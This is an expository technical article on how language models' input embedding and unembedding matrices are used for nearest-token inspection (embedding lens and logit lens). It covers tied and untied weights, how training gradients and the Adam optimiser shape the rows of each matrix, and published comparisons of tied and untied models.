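# Input embeddings and unembedding matrices as spaces for nearest-token inspection in language models

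## The two token matrices and how a nearest-token lookup works

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. Internally, the model works with vectors, each a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and two matrices link these vectors to the vocabulary. Each row of the input embedding matrix (W_E) is the vector that represents one token at the model's input. The unembedding matrix (W_U) also holds one vector per token, which the model uses at its output to score that token as a candidate to come next.

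Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what trained networks compute, also use both matrices to label directions inside a model. They find the tokens whose vectors lie closest to a direction and read those tokens as its label. This nearest-token inspection needs no training or annotated data. However, the two matrices can give quite different lists for the same direction, and researchers can't tell from the lists alone which one to believe.

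### From a token to a prediction

W_E has the shape V × d, where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and d is the width of the model, meaning the number of coordinates in each of its vectors. *Gemma* (2024) gives 256,128 rows of 2,048 numbers each for the smaller of the first two models in Google's open Gemma family.

The models at issue here are decoder-only transformers, which predict each token from the tokens before it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods, set out the path through such a model in a few equations. For the token $t_i$ at position $i$, the model looks up a row of W_E and adds a vector $p_i$ that encodes the position:

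$$x_i^0 = W_E[t_i] + p_i$$

GPT-2 and other older models add a position vector $p_i$ to the token's row. Most newer models handle position inside the attention mechanism instead, so their starting vector is exactly the token's row.

A stack of L layers follows. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward block, which works on each position separately. Neither block replaces the vector that it receives. Each computes an update and adds it:

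$$x^{l,\text{mid}} = x^l + \text{attn}^l(x^l), \qquad x^{l+1} = x^{l,\text{mid}} + \text{ffn}^l(x^{l,\text{mid}})$$

This running sum is the residual stream, and its value at one position after a given layer is a hidden state. Because every step is an addition, the last hidden state equals the token's original row plus everything the blocks have added. Zhang and colleagues leave normalisation out of these equations for simplicity. In most current models, each block works on a rescaled copy of the stream and adds its output to the original stream.

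After the last layer comes the final normalisation, which does matter for nearest-token inspection. Many recent models use RMSNorm, for which Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models*, give the formula

$$\text{RMSNorm}(h) = \frac{h}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\lVert h\rVert^2 + \varepsilon}} \odot w$$

The denominator is the typical size of a coordinate of $h$, with a small constant $\varepsilon$ (10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁶) to prevent division by zero. The vector $w$ holds one learned gain per coordinate, and $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. GPT-2 uses the older LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean of the coordinates first.

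W_U then turns the normalised vector into scores. With one row $u_v$ per token, it has the same V × d shape as W_E, and the score of token $v$, its logit, is a dot product:

$$z_v = u_v \cdot \text{Norm}(h^L), \qquad P(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_{u} e^{z_u}}$$

The expression on the right is the softmax, which makes all V scores into probabilities that sum to one. (Many papers write W_U on its side, as a d × V matrix. The numbers in it are the same.)

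Suppose the text so far is "The cat sat on the". At the last position, the stream begins as the vector for "the" and has to end as a vector with a large dot product against the W_U row for "mat" or another plausible next token. At any one position, then, the stream begins as the current token and ends as a prediction of the next one. A row of W_E therefore has to be useful to the layers that process it, while a row of W_U has to separate its token from the other candidates, given a finished hidden state. *Representational Capacity* (2026) reports that in models that learn the two matrices separately, a token's input and output vectors are largely orthogonal, meaning their cosine similarity is close to zero.

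Without layers or normalisation, a model would score token $v$ after token $s$ as $e_s \cdot u_v$, where $e_s$ is the W_E row of $s$. Two separate matrices allow a high score for "York" after "New" and a low score for "New" after "York", but a single shared matrix makes these scores equal, because $e_s \cdot e_v = e_v \cdot e_s$. With a shared matrix, the top score would also usually go to $s$ itself, because a vector tends to have its largest dot product with its own copy. A model with a shared matrix therefore depends entirely on its layers to get from the current token to the next one.

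### The lookup in three steps

*LATENTLENS* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) describes the common ways of labelling a hidden state as cases of one procedure, which starts from a set of reference vectors, each with a description.

1. Compute a score between the hidden state and every reference vector, using some similarity function.
2. Keep the k reference vectors with the highest scores.
3. Return their descriptions.

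When the reference vectors are the rows of W_E or W_U, each one's description is its token. The procedure is the same for any other vector of width d in the residual stream's space, including a probe (the weights of a small classifier trained on hidden states), a steering vector (which researchers add to the stream to change the model's behaviour) and a sparse-autoencoder feature (one of many directions into which an auxiliary network breaks hidden states down).

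Two versions dominate. The embedding lens uses the rows of W_E and scores them by cosine similarity, so that only the angle between the vectors counts:

$$s_v = \frac{h \cdot e_v}{\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert e_v\rVert}$$

The logit lens uses the rows of W_U and scores them by the dot product, after the final normalisation:

$$s_v = u_v \cdot \text{Norm}(h)$$

The versions differ in two independent choices, the matrix and the score. One can also take cosines with the rows of W_U or dot products with the rows of W_E. In a test on vision-language models, Krojer and colleagues judged 32% of image-patch vectors interpretable with the embedding lens and 24% with the logit lens. The two lenses differ in both matrix and score, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from each.

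Definitions of the logit lens also differ. Krojer and colleagues define it as the product of the hidden state with W_U, while Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, apply the normalisation first. Dividing a hidden state by its overall size scales all V scores equally and doesn't change their ranking, but the normalisation's learned gains can reorder the list.

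The logit lens repeats an operation that the model itself performs, but applies it at an earlier layer. It lists the tokens the model would favour if the remaining layers contributed nothing. The embedding lens does not correspond to any operation in an untied model, which looks up rows in W_E but never compares a hidden state with them. The cosine is therefore the researcher's choice of measure. Krojer and colleagues trace the embedding lens to work on soft prompts (trained vectors that stand in for words at the model's input) and on image and speech inputs. In all of these, researchers build vectors to enter the model where token embeddings normally enter, so W_E is an obvious place to look for their neighbours. A hidden state from layer 20 has no such connection with W_E.

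Krojer and colleagues compare both lenses to linear probing without the training step, since a lens uses a matrix the model already has instead of learning one from labelled examples. They point out that this limits the labels to single tokens, which are often fragments of words, and means using the same reference vectors for every layer. Their own method keeps the three steps but replaces the reference vectors with hidden states from a large collection of captions.

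### Tied and untied models

Tied models use one matrix for both embedding and unembedding, so W_U = W_E when both have one row per token, while untied models learn two separate matrices. Lopardo and colleagues credit tying to two 2017 papers, by Press and Wolf and by Inan and colleagues, who found that it improved recurrent networks (the main design for language models before the transformer) with fewer parameters. GPT-2 and BERT then used it. But in 2020, Chung and colleagues showed that separate matrices improved the average score on a multilingual benchmark.

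Each matrix has V × d parameters, so tying them reduces their combined count from 2Vd to Vd. Lopardo and colleagues calculate the saving for Pythia, a family of research models that EleutherAI trained without tying at every size. Pythia-70M has a width of 512, and its two matrices account for 51.4 million of its 70.4 million parameters, about 73%. Tying would shrink the whole model to 44.7 million. In Pythia-2.8B, which has a width of 2,560, the two matrices make up about 9% of the parameters, so tying would save less than 5%. The share falls because the matrices grow in proportion to the width, while the weights inside each layer grow roughly with its square. Between these two models, the width rises fivefold and the total parameter count almost fortyfold.

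A large vocabulary, however, favors sharing one matrix. The smaller Gemma model has a single shared matrix of 525 million parameters, 21% of its total, and a second would add another 525 million. *Gemma* gives reduced model size as the reason for sharing. *Kronecker Embeddings* (Shravan, 2026) calculates that a more typical vocabulary of 130,000 tokens at a width of 4,096 needs 537 million parameters per matrix. That is a large addition to a model of one or two billion parameters, but a negligible one to DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion.

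Current families mostly follow this arithmetic. Qwen3, Alibaba's open model family, is the clearest case. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) lists the choice for each size, and the three smallest dense models tie the two matrices while the three largest do not. For many other models, the best evidence is a census by Liu and colleagues, who checked the configuration and weight files of 291 public repositories in late 2026 and counted 101 tied and 190 untied. The Gemma 2, Gemma 3 and Llama entries below rest mostly on copies uploaded by a third party, though Shravan also names Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 as tied.

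| Family | Tied | Untied |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B | 8B, 14B, 32B |
| Llama 3 | 3.2 1B, 3.2 3B | 3.1 8B |
| Gemma | first generation 2B and 7B; Gemma 2 2B and 9B; Gemma 3 1B and 4B | |
| OLMo | OLMo-1B (February 2024) | OLMo-1B (July 2024), OLMo 2, OLMo 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | | V3, V3.1, V3.2 |
| gpt-oss | | 20B, 120B |
| Pythia | | all sizes |
| GPT-2 | all sizes | |

Newer large models in the census, such as GLM-5.3 and MiMo-V2.5, are also untied. But size is only a rough guide. IBM's Granite 3.3 ties its matrices at 8 billion parameters, while Pythia keeps them separate even at 14 million. The family name isn't a reliable guide either. The census lists DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B as untied, although the Qwen2.5 models of the same size are tied. Anyone running a lookup should therefore check the particular model. On Hugging Face, which hosts most open models, the setting is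 `tie_word_embeddings` in the configuration file. Where the setting was missing, Liu and colleagues counted a model as tied only if its files contained no separate output matrix.

### Where the logit lens came from

Reading hidden states through W_U goes back to *interpreting GPT*, a LessWrong forum post by the pseudonymous author nostalgebraist (2020). The post is about GPT-2, mainly the version with 1,558 million parameters and 48 layers. That model uses a single 50,257 by 1,600 matrix, W, to turn tokens into vectors at the start, and the transpose of W to turn vectors into logits at the end. Since W relates vectors to tokens at both ends of the model, nostalgebraist used it to interpret the hidden states in between.

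The results were readable. In a passage from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper, the hidden state after "an aut" gave "oreceptor" as the top prediction at one layer and the correct "oregressive" at a later one. Very early layers gave either nonsense or shallow predictions, such as a word of the right part of speech. By the middle layers, the model's final top prediction usually ranked high, and the later layers refined the order. The plots used hidden states after normalisation but without the learned gains, so the original logit lens differs slightly from today's standard definition.

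Reading intermediate hidden states through W was not guaranteed to work, because a network could rotate its vectors at every layer and compute the same predictions while being unreadable through W until the end. nostalgebraist offered two reasons why GPT-2 does not do this: each block adds to the stream, so leaving the coordinates alone is the easiest thing to learn, and weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, favours many small changes over a few big ones. If so, the early layers should still resemble the input token, but they hardly did. After a single layer, the hidden state read through W already looked more like the final output than like the input.

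After readers of the post suggested looking for the input token directly, an addendum tracked its rank at each layer. The token drops in rank quickly but often stays in the hundreds or thousands out of about 50,000, so part of the input seems to survive. In one test sentence that mentions "plasma" twice, the token stays unusually high in the ranking through the layers at its first appearance, where it is the input. At the position just before its second appearance, it climbs to the top in the last few layers as the prediction for the next token. Both readings use W, because GPT-2 has the same matrix for input and output. In an untied model, a researcher would have to choose whether to look for "plasma" in the rows of W_E or W_U.

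## How training updates input rows and output rows

In an untied model, "plasma" has one row in W_E and another in W_U. Both rows normally start as random vectors, and nothing in the training objective requires them to become similar. Every row of W_U receives a gradient at every position of the training text, while a row of W_E receives one only when its token appears in the input.

Training compares the model's predictions with real text. At each position $t$, the loss is $\mathcal{L}_t = -\log p_t(y_t)$, where $p_t$ gives the model's probabilities for the next token and $y_t$ is the token that actually comes next. The gradient of the loss with respect to a row is the direction in which a small change raises the loss fastest. The optimiser, the rule for adjusting the weights, moves the row the opposite way.

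### The gradient of an output row

Write $h_t$ for the final hidden state at position $t$ after normalisation, so that token $i$ has the logit $z_i = u_i \cdot h_t$. Putting the softmax into the loss gives

$$\mathcal{L}_t = -z_{y_t} + \log \sum_v e^{z_v}$$

The derivative of the second term with respect to $z_i$ is the probability $p_t(i)$. The first term contributes −1 if $i$ is the correct token and nothing otherwise. Since the derivative of $z_i$ with respect to $u_i$ is $h_t$, the chain rule gives

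$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_t}{\partial u_i} = \big(p_t(i) - \mathbf{1}[y_t = i]\big)\, h_t$$

where $\mathbf{1}[y_t = i]$ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for every other. A step against this gradient moves the correct token's row towards $h_t$, by an amount proportional to $1 - p_t(i)$. It moves every other row away from $h_t$, in proportion to the probability that the model wrongly gave that token. All V rows therefore move along the same line, whether or not their tokens occur anywhere in the text.

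### The gradient of an input row

W_E is at the far end of the network from the loss, so its gradient takes more steps. The loss at position $t$ first gives a gradient for the final hidden state:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_t}{\partial h_t} = \sum_v p_t(v)\, u_v - u_{y_t}$$

This is the average output row, weighted by the model's probabilities, minus the output row of the correct token. The signal then passes back through the final normalisation and every layer to the vectors that entered the model. For the input row $e_i$, the total is

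$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial e_i} = \sum_{s:\ \text{token}_s = i}\ \sum_{t \ge s} \left(\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_s^0}\right)^{\!\top} \Big(\sum_v p_t(v)\, u_v - u_{y_t}\Big)$$

The outer sum runs over the positions where token $i$ is the input, and is zero if there are none. The matrix $\partial h_t / \partial x_s^0$ describes how the final hidden state at $t$ responds to a small change in the starting vector at $s$. *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models* (Press and Wolf, 2016), the first version of their 2017 paper on tying, gives both gradients for recurrent networks, but its input gradient covers only the prediction directly after the word. In a transformer, attention carries information from each token to later positions, so a prediction hundreds of tokens after "plasma" can also update its input row.

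Because each block adds its output to the residual stream, part of the signal reaches $e_i$ without passing through any block. Ignoring the normalisation, this direct part moves the input row towards the output row of the token that came next. For example, when "York" follows "New", the row for "New" in $W_E$ moves towards the row for "York" in $W_U$. The rest of the signal passes through the attention and feed-forward weights, which can turn it in any direction. The correction to an input row therefore depends on the whole network, whereas the correction to an output row depends only on $h_t$ and one probability.

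### One step on three tokens

A model with no layers and no normalisation is small enough to work through by hand. Its vocabulary is "New", "York" and "plum", and its vectors have two coordinates. Its final hidden state is the input row of the current token. The training text contains "New" followed by "York".

The input row for "New" is (1, 1), so $h$ = (1, 1). With the output rows in the table below, all three logits equal 1 and each token gets a probability of 1/3. The output gradients are (1/3, 1/3) for "New", (−2/3, −2/3) for "York" and (1/3, 1/3) for "plum". The input gradient is the average output row, (0.5, 0.5), minus the output row for "York", which gives (0.5, −0.5). It applies only to the input row for "New". Plain gradient descent multiplies each gradient by a learning rate, here 0.3, and subtracts the result from the corresponding row.

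| Token | W_E row before | W_E row after | W_U row before | W_U row after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | (1, 1) | (0.85, 1.15) | (1, 0) | (0.9, −0.1) |
| York | (0, −1) | (0, −1) | (0, 1) | (0.2, 1.2) |
| plum | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.4, 0.4) |

After the step, the model gives "York" a 53% probability of following "New". The output row for "plum" has moved even though the token did not occur, but its input row has not changed. The mean of the three output rows is (0.5, 0.5) before and after the step.

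### Frequent, rare and unseen tokens

Token frequencies in real text differ enormously. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025) report in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* that when GPT-2's tokenizer is applied to OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, the most frequent token accounts for about 3.7% of the text and at least one vocabulary entry never occurs. Their smaller training runs process about 98,000 positions per step and take roughly 200,000 steps to cover 20 billion tokens. A token making up one ten-millionth of the text would occur about 2,000 times in such a run. Its input row would receive a gradient in about 1% of the steps, while its output row would receive one in every step, with contributions from all 98,000 positions.

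If a token never occurs in training, the gradient for its input row is always zero, so the row keeps its random starting direction. Weight decay, if applied to embeddings, only shortens the row. The token can still appear in an embedding-lens list, because any random vector has some cosine with the direction under study, but its place there carries no information.

Training still updates the output row of a token that never appears in the data. Because the token is never the target, its gradient is $\sum_t p_t(i)\, h_t$, a sum of hidden states with only positive weights, and each step moves the row away from that sum. All unseen tokens receive nearly the same updates, so their output rows should drift in a similar direction and become close neighbours. A nearest-token search in W_U for a direction that points away from typical hidden states should therefore return a list of these tokens,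 whatever the direction does in the model.

A frequent token's output row has much more to hold it in place. Pushes and pulls balance when

$$\sum_t p_t(i)\, h_t = \sum_{t:\ y_t = i} h_t$$

so the row settles once the model spreads the token's probability over hidden states in a way that matches where the token really occurs. Rare tokens must satisfy the same equation, but the right-hand side has few terms and most of their corrections are pushes.

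The input and output matrices already differ in their row lengths early in training. Lopardo and colleagues plotted row length against token frequency in OLMo-1B after 10,000 steps, or about 20 billion tokens. In the untied model, almost all input rows had lengths between 0.8 and 1.0, close to their starting lengths. The output rows had changed a great deal, and their lengths rose with token frequency up to about 10,000 occurrences in the sample of English text used for counting, then fell for the most frequent tokens.

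### The narrow cone

*Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models* (Gao, He and colleagues, 2019) introduced the pushes on rare tokens to explain a pattern in an English-to-German translation model trained with a shared matrix. The matrix's rows lay in a narrow cone, with a positive cosine between almost any two words. In contrast, rows from word2vec, an older method for learning word vectors, were spread around the origin, as were the output weights of a classifier for handwritten digits.

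Gao and colleagues called this representation degeneration and blamed the output gradient. Even "is" makes up only about 1% of their data, so at nearly every position a given word is a wrong answer, and training pushes its row away from the hidden state. They proved what happens in the extreme case of a word that never appears. With all other weights fixed, training chooses its row $u$ to minimise

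$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{t=1}^{M} \log\big(e^{h_t \cdot u} + C_t\big)$$

where $C_t$ collects the contributions of the other words. If some direction has a negative dot product with every hidden state, the loss keeps falling as $u$ grows in that direction, so the best row is infinitely long. Such a direction exists exactly when no weighted average of the hidden states equals zero. For a rare word, Gao and colleagues split the loss into sentences without the word and sentences with it. If the second group is small enough and its loss is well-behaved, the best row lies close to the one the first group alone would give. Two rare words have almost the same first group, so their rows end up near each other.

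The proof that such a direction exists relies on LayerNorm, which makes the coordinates of each hidden state sum to zero before applying its learned gains $g_j$ and biases $b_j$. The vector with coordinates $1/g_j$ therefore has the same dot product, $\sum_j b_j / g_j$, with every normalised hidden state. Unless that number is zero, this vector or its negative has a negative dot product with all of them. RMSNorm neither subtracts the mean nor adds a bias, so the guarantee does not extend to the many recent models that use it. Training still pushes the output rows of their unseen tokens away from the weighted sum of hidden states, but the best row may have a finite length.

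As a remedy, Gao and colleagues added a penalty on the average cosine between rows. It raised their base model's translation score from 27.30 to 28.38 BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with human translations. A later paper by Zhang, Gao and colleagues, *Revisiting Representation Degeneration Problem in Language Modeling*, proved that degeneration can still occur under certain conditions despite the penalty. Its abstract describes the problem as a potential flaw in weight tying, but the proof about unseen words doesn't depend on the matrix also serving as the input.

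*Too Much in Common* (Biś, Podkorytov and Liu, 2021) revised the description of the cone, finding that the rows were spread almost evenly around their own centre, which had moved away from the origin. Adding the same large vector to every row makes the cosines between them positive, even if the rows otherwise differ. The paper attributes the shift to a "common enemy effect", in which the rows for all the wrong tokens at each position move away from the same hidden state.

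### Why Adam moves the mean row

Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk pointed out that this explanation leaves out the sizes of the pushes. Adding the output gradients over the whole vocabulary gives

$$\sum_i \big(p_t(i) - \mathbf{1}[y_t = i]\big)\, h_t = (1 - 1)\, h_t = 0$$

because the probabilities sum to one and exactly one token is correct. The pull on the correct row equals all the pushes combined. Plain gradient descent multiplies every gradient by the same learning rate, so the mean output row can't move, as in the three-token example. The same is true with momentum, which replaces each gradient with a running average of recent ones. The common enemy effect alone therefore can't produce the shift.

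Language models usually train with Adam, however, which gives each weight its own step size. For each coordinate of each row, Adam keeps a running average $m_i$ of the gradient and a running average $v_i$ of the squared gradient. It then updates

$$u_i \leftarrow u_i - \eta\, \frac{\hat m_i}{\sqrt{\hat v_i} + \epsilon}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant and the hats mark a correction for the first few steps. The averages $\hat m_i$ still sum to zero over the vocabulary. After division by a different $\sqrt{\hat v_i}$ for each row, the updates generally do not.

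The three-token example shows the effect on Adam's first step, when $\hat m_i$ is the gradient and $\sqrt{\hat v_i}$ is its absolute value, so every coordinate moves by exactly the learning rate. With a rate of 0.1, "York" moves by (0.1, 0.1), while "New" and "plum" each move by (−0.1, −0.1). The pushes now outweigh the pull two to one, so the mean row moves away from the hidden state, from (0.5, 0.5) to about (0.467, 0.467).

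Over a full training run, $\hat v_i$ depends on how common the token is. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk derived this partly from theory and partly from measurements on three models. When a token is the correct answer, its average squared error does not depend on its frequency, but rare tokens are the correct answer less often. When it is a wrong answer, its average squared probability rises in proportion to its frequency. Both effects make the average squared gradient proportional to frequency. A straight-line fit to the measured values of $\hat v_i$ explained 85% of their variation on average. Since Adam divides by the square root of $\hat v_i$, a token 10,000 times rarer than another takes steps about 100 times larger for a gradient of the same size. Adam therefore enlarges steps most for the rows of rare tokens, which mostly get pushed away.

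Under plain gradient descent, the updates to an unseen token's output row shrink as the row moves away from the hidden states and the token's probability falls. Adam largely cancels this shrinkage until the gradient is about as small as $\epsilon$, because it divides by $\sqrt{\hat v_i} + \epsilon$, and $\sqrt{\hat v_i}$ shrinks along with the gradient.

The loss does not correct a shift in the mean output row $\mu$, because subtracting $\mu$ from every row lowers every logit by the same number, $\mu \cdot h_t$, and leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. In *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining*, Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg (2026) used this to stabilise training, since a large mean row can produce logits large enough to cause rounding errors. They trained models of 16 to 221 million parameters at seven learning rates, many of them deliberately high. The shift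 harmed training even in untied models, which have separate input and output matrices. Averaged over the seven rates, the final loss of these models was 0.31 to 0.51 above the best loss with standard training, and 0.03 to 0.06 above it when the mean output row was subtracted after every step.

The shift does not change a dot-product ranking of tokens in W_U, because it adds the same amount to every token's score, but it does change cosine similarities. Some researchers subtract the mean row first, as Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) do in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*.

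### Coupled Adam

If unequal step sizes cause the shift, giving all rows the same step size should remove it. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk's Coupled Adam replaces each row's $\hat v_i$ with the vocabulary average in each coordinate and leaves the rest of Adam unchanged. In the three-token example, "York" then moves by about 0.14 in each coordinate and the other two tokens each move by about −0.07, so the mean does not change.

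They trained pairs of models that differed only in the optimiser for the embedding matrix. The small runs used GPT-2's design at 125, 355 and 760 million parameters on 5, 10 and 20 billion tokens, with three random seeds each. The large runs used a more modern design at 1.3 and 2.6 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens, with one seed each. Four of the pairs show the range:

| Model and data | Optimiser | Length of mean row ÷ average row length | Isotropy | Word similarity | Test loss |
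|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M, 20B tokens | Adam | 0.82 | 0.10 | 5 | 3.03 |
| | Coupled Adam | 0.03 | 0.83 | 57 | 2.97 |
| 760M, 20B tokens | Adam | 0.73 | 0.28 | 3 | 2.68 |
| | Coupled Adam | 0.01 | 0.94 | 58 | 2.65 |
| 1.3B, 26B tokens | Adam | 0.45 | 0.50 | 53 | 2.433 |
| | Coupled Adam | 0.03 | 0.96 | 66 | 2.448 |
| 2.6B, 210B tokens | Adam | 0.41 | 0.34 | 54 | 2.131 |
| | Coupled Adam | 0.14 | 0.65 | 67 | 2.129 |

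Isotropy here is the smallest value of $\sum_i e^{c \cdot e_i}$ over the main directions $c$ of the matrix, divided by the largest. A value of 1 means that no direction stands out, and low values mean anisotropy. Word similarity is the correlation, times 100, between the cosine of two words' rows and human ratings of how alike the words are, averaged over four benchmarks.

In the smallest model, the shift hid almost everything that cosines could reveal about meaning. If all rows had equal length, a ratio of 0.82 would put the average cosine between two rows at about 0.67, which is the ratio squared. The larger models, which also differed in design, data and batch size, had a smaller shift relative to their row lengths and kept much more of the word-similarity signal under standard Adam. Coupled Adam had a small and mixed effect on prediction. In the large runs, its loss was slightly worse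 with the shorter training sets and barely better with the longer ones, but the runs were not repeated with different seeds, so it is unclear whether differences of this size are reliable.

In a more direct test of the explanation, Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk trained the embedding matrix of the 125-million-parameter model with plain gradient descent plus momentum, which the theory predicts will keep the mean fixed. On 20 billion tokens, the ratio was 0.02 and the isotropy was 0.98. Together with the Coupled Adam runs, this is strong evidence that Adam's unequal steps caused most of the shift in these models. All of these runs used tied matrices and no weight decay on the embeddings, so the figures may not apply if either condition changes.

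The optimizer also affects row length. Under standard Adam, a row's length correlated negatively with its token's frequency in every run, so the most frequent tokens tended to have shorter rows. Under Coupled Adam, the correlation was strongly positive. A few very common tokens dominate a correlation with raw frequency, so the negative correlation is consistent with Lopardo and colleagues' finding that row length decreases with frequency among the most frequent tokens in OLMo-1B.

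### When one row serves both ends

In a tied model, each row $s_i$ of the shared matrix receives the sum of the two gradients:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial s_i} = \underbrace{\sum_{s:\ \text{token}_s = i} \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x_s^0}}_{\text{input}} + \underbrace{\sum_t \big(p_t(i) - \mathbf{1}[y_t = i]\big)\, h_t}_{\text{output}}$$

Press and Wolf compared the input and output terms of a shared matrix's gradient at a single position. The current input token's row gets both terms, but its output term is usually small because words seldom appear twice in a row and a trained model gives the current word little probability of coming next. Every other row gets only the output term. Press and Wolf concluded that a shared matrix should resemble an untied model's output matrix more than its input matrix. To test this, they compared the cosines of word pairs across separately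 trained matrices. In their larger recurrent network, the shared matrix's cosines had a rank correlation of 0.77 with those of the untied output matrix and 0.45 with those of the untied input matrix. Lopardo and colleagues found a similar imbalance in a transformer, tied OLMo-1B, where about 70% of the gradient early in training came from the output side.

Tying also breaks the rule that the gradients sum to zero. In the three-token example, suppose the shared rows are (1, 1) for "New", (0, 1) for "York" and (0.5, 0.5) for "plum". The model then gives "New" a 58% probability of following itself, since models without layers tend to predict the input token when they share a matrix. The output gradients still cancel, but the input gradient for the "New" row, about (0.68, −0.11), does not, so even plain gradient descent moves the mean row. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk suspect that this is why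 some shift remained under Coupled Adam, where the ratio reached 0.14 in their longest run, but they did not train untied models to check.

When the input and output embeddings share a matrix, an unseen token no longer keeps its random starting vector, as it would in a separate input matrix. The output gradient moves its row along with those of other rare tokens, and the model uses that same row as the token's input embedding if the token ever appears in a prompt.

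## Tied and untied matrices after training

Lopardo and colleagues conclude that a shared matrix ends up close to the output matrix an untied model learns, rather than close to the input matrix or midway between the two. They base this on three pairs of public models and some training runs of their own.

| Tied model | Untied model | Known differences besides tying |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B (February 2024) | OLMo-1B (July 2024) | version of the training data |
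| GPT-Neo-2.7B | Pythia-2.8B | vocabulary (36,938 tokens in common), some design details |
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | size and width, possibly training data |

None of these pairs is a controlled experiment, because the models in each pair differ in something besides tying. The OLMo models are the most closely matched. Each model was also trained only once, so nobody knows how much the results would vary with a different random seed.

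### How far the rows move

In an untied model, researchers can track the input and output matrices separately. Lopardo and colleagues did this with checkpoints of OLMo-1B, computing the cosine between each row and its starting value. By step 20,000, the average was about 0.56 for output rows and 0.87 for input rows, so the output rows had changed direction more. In OLMo-7B, the averages at step 50,000 were about 0.38 for output rows and 0.75 for input rows.

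Most of the difference between the two matrices arises early in training. In Pythia-1B, the rows' average cosine similarity to their starting values was about 0.79 for the output matrix and 0.92 for the input matrix at the first checkpoint after the start. After roughly 4,000 steps, the two matrices changed at similar rates. By the end of training, the averages were 0.21 for the output rows and 0.32 for the input rows, so the untied input rows, though slower to change at first, had also turned most of the way towards a right angle with their random starting values.

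Lopardo and colleagues attribute the faster output drift to stronger gradients near the loss, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Adam largely cancels differences in gradient size. A likelier cause is that input rows are updated less often.

### Lining up the matrices

Two matrices can hold the same relationships between tokens and still look unrelated, because one may be a rotated copy of the other. Lopardo and colleagues therefore measured the cosine between a token's rows in the two matrices without alignment, after the best rotation (Procrustes alignment), and after the best linear map, which can also stretch and skew the space. They also measured neighbour overlap (KNN@10), the share of a token's ten nearest neighbours in one matrix that are also among its ten nearest in the other. Neighbour overlap needs no map, since rotating a matrix leaves its neighbour lists unchanged.

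| Matrices compared | No map | Rotation | Linear map | KNN@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OLMo-1B** | | | | |
| untied input, untied output | 0.012 | 0.440 | 0.574 | 0.455 |
| untied output, tied | 0.014 | 0.669 | 0.719 | 0.733 |
| untied input, tied | 0.001 | 0.420 | 0.525 | 0.496 |
| **Pythia-2.8B and GPT-Neo-2.7B** | | | | |
| untied input, untied output | −0.001 | 0.456 | 0.518 | 0.611 |
| untied output, tied | 0.001 | 0.507 | 0.637 | 0.408 |
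| untied input, tied | 0.000 | 0.376 | 0.507 | 0.372 |
| **Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B** | | | | |
| untied input, untied output | | | | 0.366 |
| untied output, tied | | | | 0.710 |
| untied input, tied | | | | 0.366 |

(The two Qwen3 models have different widths, which rules out a comparison of rows.)

The first column matters most for anyone who might use one matrix to search the other's space. Within a single untied model, the average cosine between a token's input row and output row is almost exactly zero, which agrees with *Representational Capacity*. A direction that points at "plasma" in W_U is therefore usually unrelated to the row for "plasma" in W_E. A rotation raises the average to about 0.45, so the two matrices share some structure, but in different orientations.

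#### What a rotation achieves by chance

A rotation in 2,048 dimensions has about 2.1 million adjustable angles, so it can partly align even random matrices. Lopardo and colleagues give no chance level for this score, so the estimate below is a separate calculation.

Take two matrices $A$ and $B$ whose V rows are independent random unit vectors of width d. The best rotation $R$ maximises the average cosine,

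$$\frac{1}{V}\sum_v (a_v R)\cdot b_v = \frac{1}{V}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(R^\top A^\top B\big)$$

and the maximum is the sum of the singular values of $A^\top B$, divided by V. (Singular values are the factors by which a matrix stretches space along its main axes.) Each entry of this d × d matrix is a sum of V random products and has a typical size of $\sqrt{V}/d$. For a large random square matrix, the average singular value is $8/(3\pi) \approx 0.85$ times the typical entry times $\sqrt{d}$. Adding d of them and dividing by V gives

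$$\frac{1}{V}\cdot d \cdot 0.85\,\frac{\sqrt{V}}{d}\,\sqrt{d} = 0.85\sqrt{\frac{d}{V}}$$

OLMo-1B has width $d = 2{,}048$ and $V = 50{,}304$ rows, so its chance level is about 0.17. A similar calculation for an unrestricted linear map gives $\sqrt{d/V}$, or about 0.20. In the Pythia comparison, the wider model and smaller shared vocabulary raise these levels to about 0.22 and 0.26.

The final rotation scores of 0.42 to 0.67 for OLMo are therefore well above chance, though 0.42 is a weaker result than it would be if the chance score were zero. For neighbour overlap, the chance score is close to zero, because two random lists of ten from 50,000 tokens would share on average about 0.02% of their entries.

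The rotation scores can also be inflated by a shift common to all rows. Adam moves the mean output row away from the origin, and a rotation that lines up the two mean rows raises every token's cosine. If the mean row is half as long as the average row in both matrices, this alone contributes about 0.25. An untied input matrix does not receive the output-side updates that cause this shift, so the shift could favour the match between tied and output matrices even if no token resembled its counterpart. Lopardo and colleagues do not mention subtracting the mean rows first.

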